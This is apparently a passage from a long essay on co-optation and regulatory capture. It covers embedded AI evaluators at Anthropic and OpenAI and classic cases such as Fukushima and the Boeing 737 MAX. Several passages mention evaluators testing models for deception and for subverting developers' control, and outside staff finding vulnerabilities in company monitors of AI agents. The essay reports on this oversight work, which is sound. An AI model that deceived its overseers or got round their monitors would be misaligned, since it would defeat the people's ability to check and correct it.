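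FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft argued in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022) that the problem went well beyond one sponsor. They compared the field with medicine, where people have long worried about companies paying for research on their own products. Their main concern was research that never gets done, because a scholar who hopes for a grant or a job from a technology company may choose a safer topic without leaving any visible sign of that choice. They also thought the conference neglected the people most affected by automated systems.

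The argument is plausible but hard to test, because no one can observe the papers that researchers chose not to write. FAccT published Gebru's paper, so corporate ties did not keep the best-known criticism of that period off its programme. One could compare researchers' topics before and after they take company money, but companies may tend to fund researchers who already prefer safe topics.

### Access as an argument for going inside

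A related dispute divides AI ethics, which has mostly dealt with present injustices and harms, from AI safety, which has concentrated on risks from more capable systems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four ways the two camps can deal with each other. They can try to discredit each other, refuse to engage, coexist by working separately at the same conferences, or practice "critical bridging", in which they state their disagreements openly and work together on shared problems.

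Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see "superficial co-optation" as one of the risks of peaceful coexistence. The term describes one camp invoking the other's concerns as cover without changing its own methods or priorities. This can happen without anyone joining anything, so it is closer to absorption than to what Selznick described.

They also compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers on AI ethics with those of 1,780 on AI safety. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. These shared concerns give them something to work on together, and examples of bridging include jointly designed evaluations. Abstracts cannot show whether such cooperation would leave both sides as critical as before.

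Joint work on transparency is difficult because the companies hold the evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside the companies to get it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that outsiders have usually received only the finished model, shortly before its release. A dangerous model could do harm inside the company long before then. Many risks also depend on how the company uses and monitors its models, which evaluators cannot learn from testing a model alone. Apollo adds that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

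Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But short visits have already produced evidence that was unavailable to outsiders. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI in three weeks, with similar results.

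The outsiders brought in for the Hugging Face investigation had too little time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators at first had two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up with six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results often lacked key details or were wrong.

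### METR's team at Anthropic

The arrangement with the widest access so far began in October 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators are meant to see that material and report the evidence and their conclusions. Anthropic says they should be expert, independent and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

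NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six METR researchers have Anthropic hardware and office space. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

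NDTV lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR, but UA.News gives the same three as examples of what Anthropic may ask METR to remove from its publications. The difference is important because evaluators must have seen the architecture to say whether it affects the risk, even if they may not publish it.

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval, and can publicly question any redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed. METR has said its report will describe the limits on its access and scope. The day before the announcement, it proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff.

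NDTV describes three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level, like METR, can publish without approval, but they receive less information. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A favourable review from an evaluator at this level is weaker evidence than the same review from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

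#### Money and dependence

METR depends on donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Losing the free model use that companies provide would hurt METR, but it could presumably buy much of it.

METR depends on Anthropic much more for access than for money. Another donor can replace one who withdraws, but nobody else can supply Anthropic's internal records. If METR could lose its desks at Anthropic over a harsh report, its staff have a reason to soften the report even though no money changes hands. An evaluator with teams at several companies would be less exposed, since losing access to one would not end its work.

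Anthropic has compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison holds for daily access. But Anthropic chose METR and invited it in voluntarily, whereas a bank can neither choose its inspectors nor remove them.

#### Results so far

Some evidence suggests that outsiders changed Anthropic before the team published anything. The company gave up the veto it had held over METR's reviews in the spring, which was accommodation, whatever its purpose in inviting the team. NDTV, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

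The fear of leaks had some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with people inside several AI companies will be an attractive target. That risk justifies keeping some secrets from it, but it is a better reason for the companies to help it with security.

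The embedded team had published no report by 23 November, when METR's list of publications contained nothing labelled as the team's work. Since the announcement, METR had published two more reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and a study of how fast the company was improving its models. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish described that study as "separate from" the embedding, in the post that ETV Bharat reproduces. The two overlapped in time, since METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Less than six weeks had passed since the announcement, so the lack of a report is not yet cause for suspicion.

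The study can still serve as a benchmark, because its terms let Anthropic redact anything non-public, whereas the new terms allow redactions only in narrow categories. The new terms will have made a real difference if the embedded team reports on the same subject and can publish what the study had to leave out, but very little difference if the permitted categories turn out to cover the same material.

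Working inside may also change METR's judgement. If METR raised fewer objections, that would not settle whether it had, because a team that sees more evidence should be able to drop some. One test would be to give the same risk report to METR's embedded team and to an equally expert outside group, then examine the objections that only the outsiders raise. If METR can point to internal evidence that answers them, even in general terms, access has improved its judgement. If it just no longer finds them worth raising, its new colleagues may have changed its mind without giving it a reason.

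### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic and give embedded evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms differ considerably.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports from the published terms that they will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

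METR will look for misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning, and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to check models for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of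 Goodfire's independence, but a company that OpenAI considered buying is still an odd choice of outside assessor.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Subversion by models, in four parts | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the team | Staff on an approved list, others through OpenAI | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
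| Publication | No veto, narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Two reports, with redactions Apollo can explain | Nothing about models used only internally |

#### Conversations with employees

The rules on talking to staff drew the sharpest criticism. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the team and is not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to continue the conversation under that rule.

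Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer on the list mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs. If it has no access to the right logs, it can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions, so readers would not learn that the system was off.

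Such a rule has decent reasons behind it. Employees can be mistaken, and a company should be able to correct an error before publication. A right of reply would also achieve this, without letting the company decide whether the statement appears.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. People often tell colleagues things there that they would not put in a document for outsiders. The three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed also found the terms inadequate. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues during the negotiations, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", because Altman had already promised the access.

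OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. All this may be true, and it explains why a first phase might be small, but not why OpenAI promised so much in September. The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had published more generous terms a month earlier.

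Judged by the four questions that apply to any reply, OpenAI has accommodated part of the request for embedded evaluators. It gave four capable organisations access to material that outsiders could not see before, though no law required it to. It has absorbed the request for employee-level access, at least for now, because it acknowledged that the relationships should deepen but did not say when or how far.

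thezvi points to what may be the most serious omission, which is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR can publish on Anthropic's practices, so it can ask whether the company did what it said. At OpenAI, the agreed subjects are mostly the models and the tests.

#### How much the assessors conceded

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that an investigation is not independent if the company controls so much of it. In many cases, OpenAI approves both the individual team members and the staff they may speak to. OpenAI does hold most of the power over selection, agenda and duration, but Apollo has kept a good deal of power over publication. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

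On 29 September, Apollo Research wrote that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. A day later, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warned that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Seven weeks after the first post, it accepted terms well short of the employee-level access it had called necessary.

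This could be the start of co-optation, in which a critic lowers its standard to gain access. It could equally be a sensible bargain, since Apollo called the arrangement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation and so did not claim that it met the standard. The evaluator's later behaviour should distinguish the two. If it has only compromised, it will keep saying that the access is too narrow and will refuse to certify anything it could not examine. If it has changed its mind to suit its host, it will start to describe the narrow access as sufficient.

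The terms of the next assessment will show how willing OpenAI is to change. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks. It would cover more models and give Transluce deeper access to the alignment tests, along with information on how the results affect release decisions. Of the improvements OpenAI has mentioned, this is the easiest to check because it has a rough date and a list of what Transluce should receive.

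## Regulatory capture: when the overseer adopts the industry's view

An evaluator who works inside a company may gradually come to see its risks as the company does. The same can happen to a government regulator, even one with its own offices and the power to say no. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Unlike a co-opted critic, whom the company brings inside, a captured regulator stays outside and keeps its legal powers, but uses them much as the industry would like.

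### Favours, facts and friends

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler described regulation as a trade. Politicians need votes and money, which an organised industry can supply. In return, the industry wants things only a government can provide, such as subsidies and limits on new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since Congress created the board in 1938. He concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Dickinson quotes this conclusion in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026).

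The public tends to do badly in this trade because its losses are spread across many people. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $100 million each and save 100 million people $20 each. The public would gain $2 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company can justify spending millions to stop it, while few people will even write a letter to save $20. An official may understand the critics and still see that siding with them would anger powerful companies and win little support.

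A regulator can also depend on the industry for its facts. When a critic says that a valve is unsafe, the regulator's staff may have to ask the operator, because nobody else has the test results. The regulator then gives the operator's answer as its own. This can go wrong even if the operator answers every question truthfully, because the operator may never mention a test that the regulator didn't know about.

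The law scholar James Kwak added a third form, cultural capture, in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013). American financial regulators had loosened their rules before the crash of 2008, and Kwak thought the banks had partly persuaded them that this was good for the public. ProMarket lists his three mechanisms: regulators are more likely to accept a position from people they regard as part of their own group, from people of higher status, and from people they know socially. An official who studied with bankers, admires them and meets them at dinner may adopt their view without feeling any pressure, and may assume that a critic with an equally good argument doesn't understand banking.

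In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak wrote that the hard part of his idea was telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology". An official who believed in free markets long before meeting a banker would have made many of the same decisions as a captured one.

### Carpenter's standard of proof

If capture needs no bribe, it is easy to allege and hard to disprove. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter therefore proposed a standard of proof in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), which appeared in the same book as Kwak's chapter. The accuser has to show three things:

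1. a defensible account of what the public interest requires,
2. a shift of policy away from it and towards what the industry wants, and
3. action by the industry that was intended to produce the shift.

An industry's satisfaction with a rule does not prove that the regulator has been captured. The operator of a plant on an estuary will be pleased if the regulator lets it leave its backup pumps 4 metres above sea level, but the decision is still right if the pump room really is watertight.

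The third requirement, intent, fits the trade Stigler describes better than the dinners Kwak describes, because bankers who simply share a regulator's outlook may not intend to change anything. The public can still be served just as badly. Restricting lobbying would not help much in such cases, but hiring officials from more varied backgrounds might.

Carpenter and his co-editor, David Moss, also separated weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry has made regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Only strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, is a reason to abolish the regulator. People who find evidence of weak capture often argue as if it were strong.

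### Japan's nuclear regulator

In July 2012, a Japanese parliamentary commission called the Fukushima disaster man-made and the country's nuclear oversight a typical example of regulatory capture. The commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor, had interviewed more than 1,100 people.

Much of the report concerns the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the main regulator. The commission found that since 2006 both NISA and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, but gave it no specific instructions. NISA had accepted the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method for estimating tsunami heights without checking whether it was valid. The commission considered the power companies' part in developing that method improper. NISA published nothing about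 its discussions with TEPCO, so outsiders could not know there was anything to object to.

In June 2009, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked at a NISA panel why TEPCO's earthquake review had left out the great tsunami of 869. NISA accepted TEPCO's interim review that summer and left tsunamis for later. This was absorption, since nobody said Okamura was wrong and nothing at the plant changed. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a wave at the plant could reach 15.7 metres, but it did not give NISA this figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

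The commission's most telling evidence concerns a different rule, in which a second official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, told operators that they need not prepare for a long loss of all power. It then asked the operators to write the justification. A regulator that has reached its own conclusion doesn't normally need the industry to supply the reasons afterwards.

Carpenter's first element is easy to establish here because hardly anyone would deny that the public interest required a nuclear plant to survive a flood that its operator and regulator both knew was possible. The third is also well supported. The commission found that TEPCO worked through the power companies' federation to resist new safety rules because they could interrupt operations at its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits.

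The shift is harder to prove because the regulators mostly failed to make a rule stricter, and they might have failed even without pressure. They had publicly committed themselves to the idea that the plants were safe, so a strict new rule would have embarrassed them too. After the attacks of September 2001, American regulators ordered plants to prepare for losing their normal cooling and power. NISA knew of these measures but did not pass them on to TEPCO. The commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident. It proved all three elements fairly well for the blackout rule. For the tsunami, it proved that TEPCO delayed and that NISA tolerated the delay, but it showed less clearly that TEPCO's lobbying was the reason.

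### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US House transportation committee published a report on its investigation in September 2020, written by the committee's Democratic majority. Leading Republicans on the committee disputed the report's account of the certification system.

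The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing. Selected Boeing employees checked designs on the FAA's behalf while remaining on Boeing's payroll. About 1,500 people did this work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50. The FAA had good reason to delegate, since it could hardly employ a specialist in every part of an airliner. An official expert panel endorsed the practice in January 2020, after both crashes.

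The committee showed how facts failed to reach the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the FAA did not hear of it. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, since calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed. Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines also promised $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

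Much of this was concealment, and FAA engineers could not have adopted the industry's view of a test they had never heard of. The committee's evidence on the rudder cables comes closer to showing capture. Several FAA specialists wanted Boeing to protect the cables better against fragments from a broken engine, but FAA managers overruled them in Boeing's favour. The managers had the relevant information and their own experts' advice. They could still have been acting honestly, because earlier 737s had flown for decades with similar cables.

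After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The estimate makes the first of Carpenter's elements unusually precise because it came from the regulator itself.

It is well documented that the concealment was intentional. In a settlement in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted one of them the following year. The committee also proved that individual decisions shifted, including how much training pilots received. It did not prove that delegation resulted from capture or that delegation caused the crashes. To show the latter, it would have needed reason to think that FAA staff working alone would have caught the fault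 in MCAS, and with so few specialists they might well have missed it.

### How experts think AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), an early study of capture in AI policy, used a definition adapted from Carpenter's. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

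| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that rules would lose an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence through academics | 10 | Paying for university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Presenting engineers who build AI as the only real experts |
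| Influence through the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Funding candidates who oppose regulation |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing down the bodies that write standards |
| Information overload | 1 | Many companies commenting on one federal framework |

The counts show how many interviews raised each channel as important, not how well it works. An expert can easily see an advertisement but may never learn of a private threat. Still, the experts talked much more about companies setting the agenda than about money changing hands. One former congressional staffer compared it to arguing with the military about a battle plan using the military's own statistics. Kwak thought regulators had come to identify with banks, but none of the experts reported this happening with AI companies.

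Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Wei and colleagues also had difficulty applying Carpenter's first element, because the experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Anyone who alleges capture in AI policy therefore has to say which of these goals the policy undermines.

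Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) worked without such a standard in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a larger and angrier study. They sorted the contents of 100 news articles into 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances, but they say plainly that they did not measure how much capture there is. Their list includes companies ignoring copyright or privacy law, which may be illegal but need not influence any regulator. Two people read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they then settled their differences by discussion.

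The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that the researchers' circle had collected because they concerned capture, but in only 3% of 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. The list is useful for deciding where to look for capture, but not for estimating how often it occurs.

### Safety tools and Senate hearings

Companies can also influence regulation with technology that protects people. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge borrow legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. End-to-end encryption, for example, keeps messages private, but it also leaves the company with no readable messages to hand over when a regulator asks. Yew and Judge argue that people who look at the protection may overlook this legal advantage, but they do not claim that such tools fail to protect people.

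Their example of changing the law is AI safety testing. In their safety frameworks, companies present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous. But when governments propose binding rules, the companies describe the science of testing as immature. OpenAI told the US government this in 2023, and Dario Amodei made the same point in 2024 about SB 1047, a proposed California safety law. He wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary tests look more scientific, while governments can put off binding rules.

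The two positions are consistent, because a rough test may be good enough for a policy that a company can revise next month and too rough for a law that takes years to amend. The argument becomes an excuse if nobody says how good the tests would have to be before a law could rely on them. Anthropic supported a later California law, SB 53, so it did not use the immaturity of the science against every binding rule. Yew and Judge show that companies made a convenient argument, but to meet Carpenter's standard they would also need to show that it changed what legislators did and that this harmed the public.

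Their better evidence that lobbying worked comes from Europe. Google asked in 2021 for the EU's AI Act to exclude open-source software, and the final law exempted many free and open-source systems. This is consistent with capture, but equally consistent with legislators agreeing that volunteer programmers should not face the same duties as large companies.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She found senators repeating three ideas that industry witnesses promoted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it serve American values. Sam Altman told the senators that OpenAI's current systems could not yet help to cure cancer. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's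 chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification.

Leach is persuasive about how much the senators and the companies had in common, but less so about who influenced whom. She quotes an NVIDIA executive saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle and then Senator Cory Booker using "the same metaphor". But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker can't have taken the metaphor from the executive's testimony. The witnesses were also more mixed than the overwhelmingly industrial group she describes. Her appendix puts eight of the 21 solely in the technology industry. Five others had past or present ties to it, but they included critics such as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI.

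The senators did more than repeat what suited the companies. In September 2023, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed that developers of the most advanced models should need a licence from an independent body. But Altman had suggested licensing to the subcommittee that May, so a follower of Stigler could take the proposal as evidence of capture too.

### The same charge from opposite sides

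In October 2025 David Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups. On this view, large companies talk about catastrophe because strict rules would burden their smaller rivals more. For example, compliance costs of $5 million a year would take half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion.

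The size of that burden depends on whom the law covers. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer for SB 53, but not for a law without such an exemption. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also doubted that barriers to entry matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A cost that high would keep small companies out even without regulation.

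Dickinson makes a broader version of Sacks's argument. He expects laws written for a particular technology to entrench the largest companies, and would rather have general rules on fraud, negligence and contract govern AI. Courts are harder for an industry to capture, but they mostly act after someone has been harmed, which is a poor way to deal with a catastrophe. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also opposes a central AI regulator, but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. It adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professionals threatened by AI might press such a regulator to protect them.

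Critics on the other side think the industry wants weak rules that it can enforce on itself. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that the US government let industry expertise lead its approach to AI, while much of the industry fought even the narrow SB 1047. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf, who studies technology and politics, makes a similar charge against Amodei's September call for a slowdown. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that evaluators inside AI companies will be ineffective unless a government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

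Karpf's best argument is about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator at the next desk who has the same skills and earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Hoping for that job could soften the evaluator's reports long before any offer. Legal powers would not remove this temptation. The financial regulators Kwak studied had plenty of them and still came to agree with the banks.

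Sacks and Karpf want opposite policies, but both suspect that Anthropic supports regulation to gain an advantage over its rivals. Karpf objects that Amodei wants the government to require testing that Anthropic already does, which would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more. The former staffer who made the comparison with the military also described this motive to Wei and colleagues. The suspicion is reasonable, but a company that adopts a good safeguard early will always gain when the law requires it of everyone, so judging such a law by who gains would rule out every safeguard that a responsible company had tried first. It is better to ask whether the safeguard works and whether the law leaves out others that Anthropic would find expensive.

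Both charges can also be true, each of a different rule or a different part of one bill. Anthropic's draft of October 2026 drew complaints that it covered too many companies and that it barely restrained the largest ones. Accusers have interests too. Sacks is a technology investor, and Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture.

### How to recognise honest agreement

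Regulators often agree with an industry because the industry is right. A single agreement is therefore weak evidence. Suppose that an honest regulator would side with the industry in 70% of disputes and a captured one in 95%. If an observer starts with a 20% suspicion of capture, one decision for the industry should raise it only to about 25%. Ten in a row would raise it to 84%:

0.2 × 0.95^10 / (0.2 × 0.95^10 + 0.8 × 0.7^10) ≈ 0.84.

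Inferring capture from how often a regulator sides with companies assumes that the disputes are a fair sample. If companies only contest the decisions they expect to win, an honest regulator will also agree with them nearly every time. A single costly refusal is more informative. For example, if a captured regulator refuses 5% of the time and an honest one 30%, a refusal multiplies the odds that the regulator is honest rather than captured by six.

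The order of events is often better evidence of capture than a tally of decisions. An investigator can compare a regulator's draft from before a meeting with the company to its decision afterwards. A change of mind is appropriate if the company supplied a new test result and the regulator checked it, but it needs another explanation if the company only objected. Investigators can also look at who wrote the reasons for a decision, which was the damning detail in the case of the Japanese blackout rule.

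Another regulator with the same facts can serve as a comparison, as the Americans did for Japan. It should have less contact with the industry and have reached its view independently. Many countries had accepted the 737 MAX on the strength of the FAA's approval, so their agreement added little evidence that the approval was sound.

Cultural capture calls for a different test, because a regulator who shares the industry's outlook will have sincere reasons for their decisions and orderly records. Researchers could give officials the same technical objection, telling half of them that it came from a company's engineer and half that it came from a campaigner. If the officials took it seriously only when they thought it came from the engineer, they would be responding to status. The experiment would not show whether the industry had caused the bias, which Carpenter requires to establish capture.

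Most of these checks need records that outsiders can see. Yew and Judge cite a 2025 report that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, often did not publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them. It gave security and commercial secrecy as its reasons, which can both be good reasons. But if such a body agrees with a company in private, outsiders can't tell whether evidence persuaded it. The body could at least record its view of a model before the company responds, and let a parliamentary committee compare that with its final advice.

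## Self-description: what institutions say they are and what they do

An institution's self-description is its account of what it is, what it is for and how it works. It may be a mission statement, a safety policy, an emergency plan or a prospectus for investors. Japan's nuclear regulators had already described the country's reactors to the public as safe, which gave them a reason to avoid a strict rule on blackouts.

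### Luhmann on how organisations observe themselves

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought of an organisation as a network of decisions, each of which takes earlier ones as given. In *Organization and Decision*, published in German in 2000, he argued that nobody can survey all these decisions at once. People inside the organisation therefore rely on a simplified account of the whole, and use it to judge what is and isn't the organisation's business.

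An institution also has to interpret criticism through its account of itself. Luhmann's *Ecological Communication* (1986) makes a similar argument about pollution. Courts ask whether an act is legal and companies ask what it will cost, so a court treats a poisoned river as a breached permit, while a company treats it as a fine or a lost customer. If the damage is legal and costs the company nothing, both may overlook it.

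Suppose the operator of the plant on the estuary describes itself as a company that meets every safety standard. When a critic complains that the backup pumps are too low, staff will look up the standard. If the standard is based on a 3-metre flood, they can honestly close the complaint, because pumps at 4 metres comply. If the company instead promised to keep the fuel cool in any credible flood, staff would have to check whether such a flood could reach the pumps.

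Luhmann's idea that institutions translate criticism into their own terms helps to explain honest misunderstandings, such as the Windscale judge hearing a complaint about the system as an attack on people's integrity. But every reply is in somebody's terms, even one that fixes the problem, so the idea doesn't predict which criticisms will fail. Translation can also improve a criticism, as when "the plant feels unsafe" becomes a flood height that someone can measure. Researchers could test the idea by sending many operators the same objection, worded for half of them in the language of their own safety policy. If the wording didn't change what the operators did, self-description would matter less than Luhmann thought.

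He also distinguished risk from danger. A possible loss is a risk to the people whose decision may cause it, and a danger to those who would suffer from someone else's decision. An operator can regard a flood as a risk it has weighed and accepted. Its neighbours never accepted that risk, so they may keep objecting even if they agree with the operator's figures.

### Decoupling and fantasy documents

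*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, explains why organisations often don't work as they say they do. Organisations adopt departments, procedures and job titles partly because other people think a proper organisation has them. These structures bring legitimacy and money, but may not suit the work. An organisation can decouple the structures from the work, keeping them to satisfy outsiders while the work goes on much as before. Managers then avoid inspecting the work closely and assume in good faith that everyone is doing their job.

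Meyer and Rowan did not regard the gap between what an institution says and what it does as fraud. The gap may do little harm in a school, but it is more serious in a hazardous plant, where managers who avoid inspection may not learn that their staff have stopped following a procedure.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) later described another kind of gap, in which an organisation follows its policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. A plant might test its pumps every month, as promised, even though the tests don't show whether it could withstand a flood. An auditor who only compared policy with practice would find no fault.

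Disaster plans are especially easy to decouple from practice because people rarely have to carry them out. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called some of them "fantasy documents". Planners write these with hardly any relevant experience, and the plans mainly serve to persuade people that somebody is in control. Clarke studied plans for cleaning up a large oil spill in Alaska, evacuating the area around a nuclear plant on Long Island, and recovering from a nuclear war. Planners often made an unfamiliar disaster seem manageable by comparing it to something people had survived, for example by treating a nuclear war like a natural disaster.

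The Alaskan plan was tested in March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Cleanup equipment was supposed to arrive within about five hours but took more than twice as long, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

Clarke's charge holds even if planners sincerely believe in such a plan. One can check a plan by asking what experience supports each of its figures and whether anyone has rehearsed it at full scale. The disasters that the other two plans were written for never happened, and Clarke chose his cases to show how such plans reassure people. His book therefore can't show how many emergency plans are fantasies.

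### When talk changes practice

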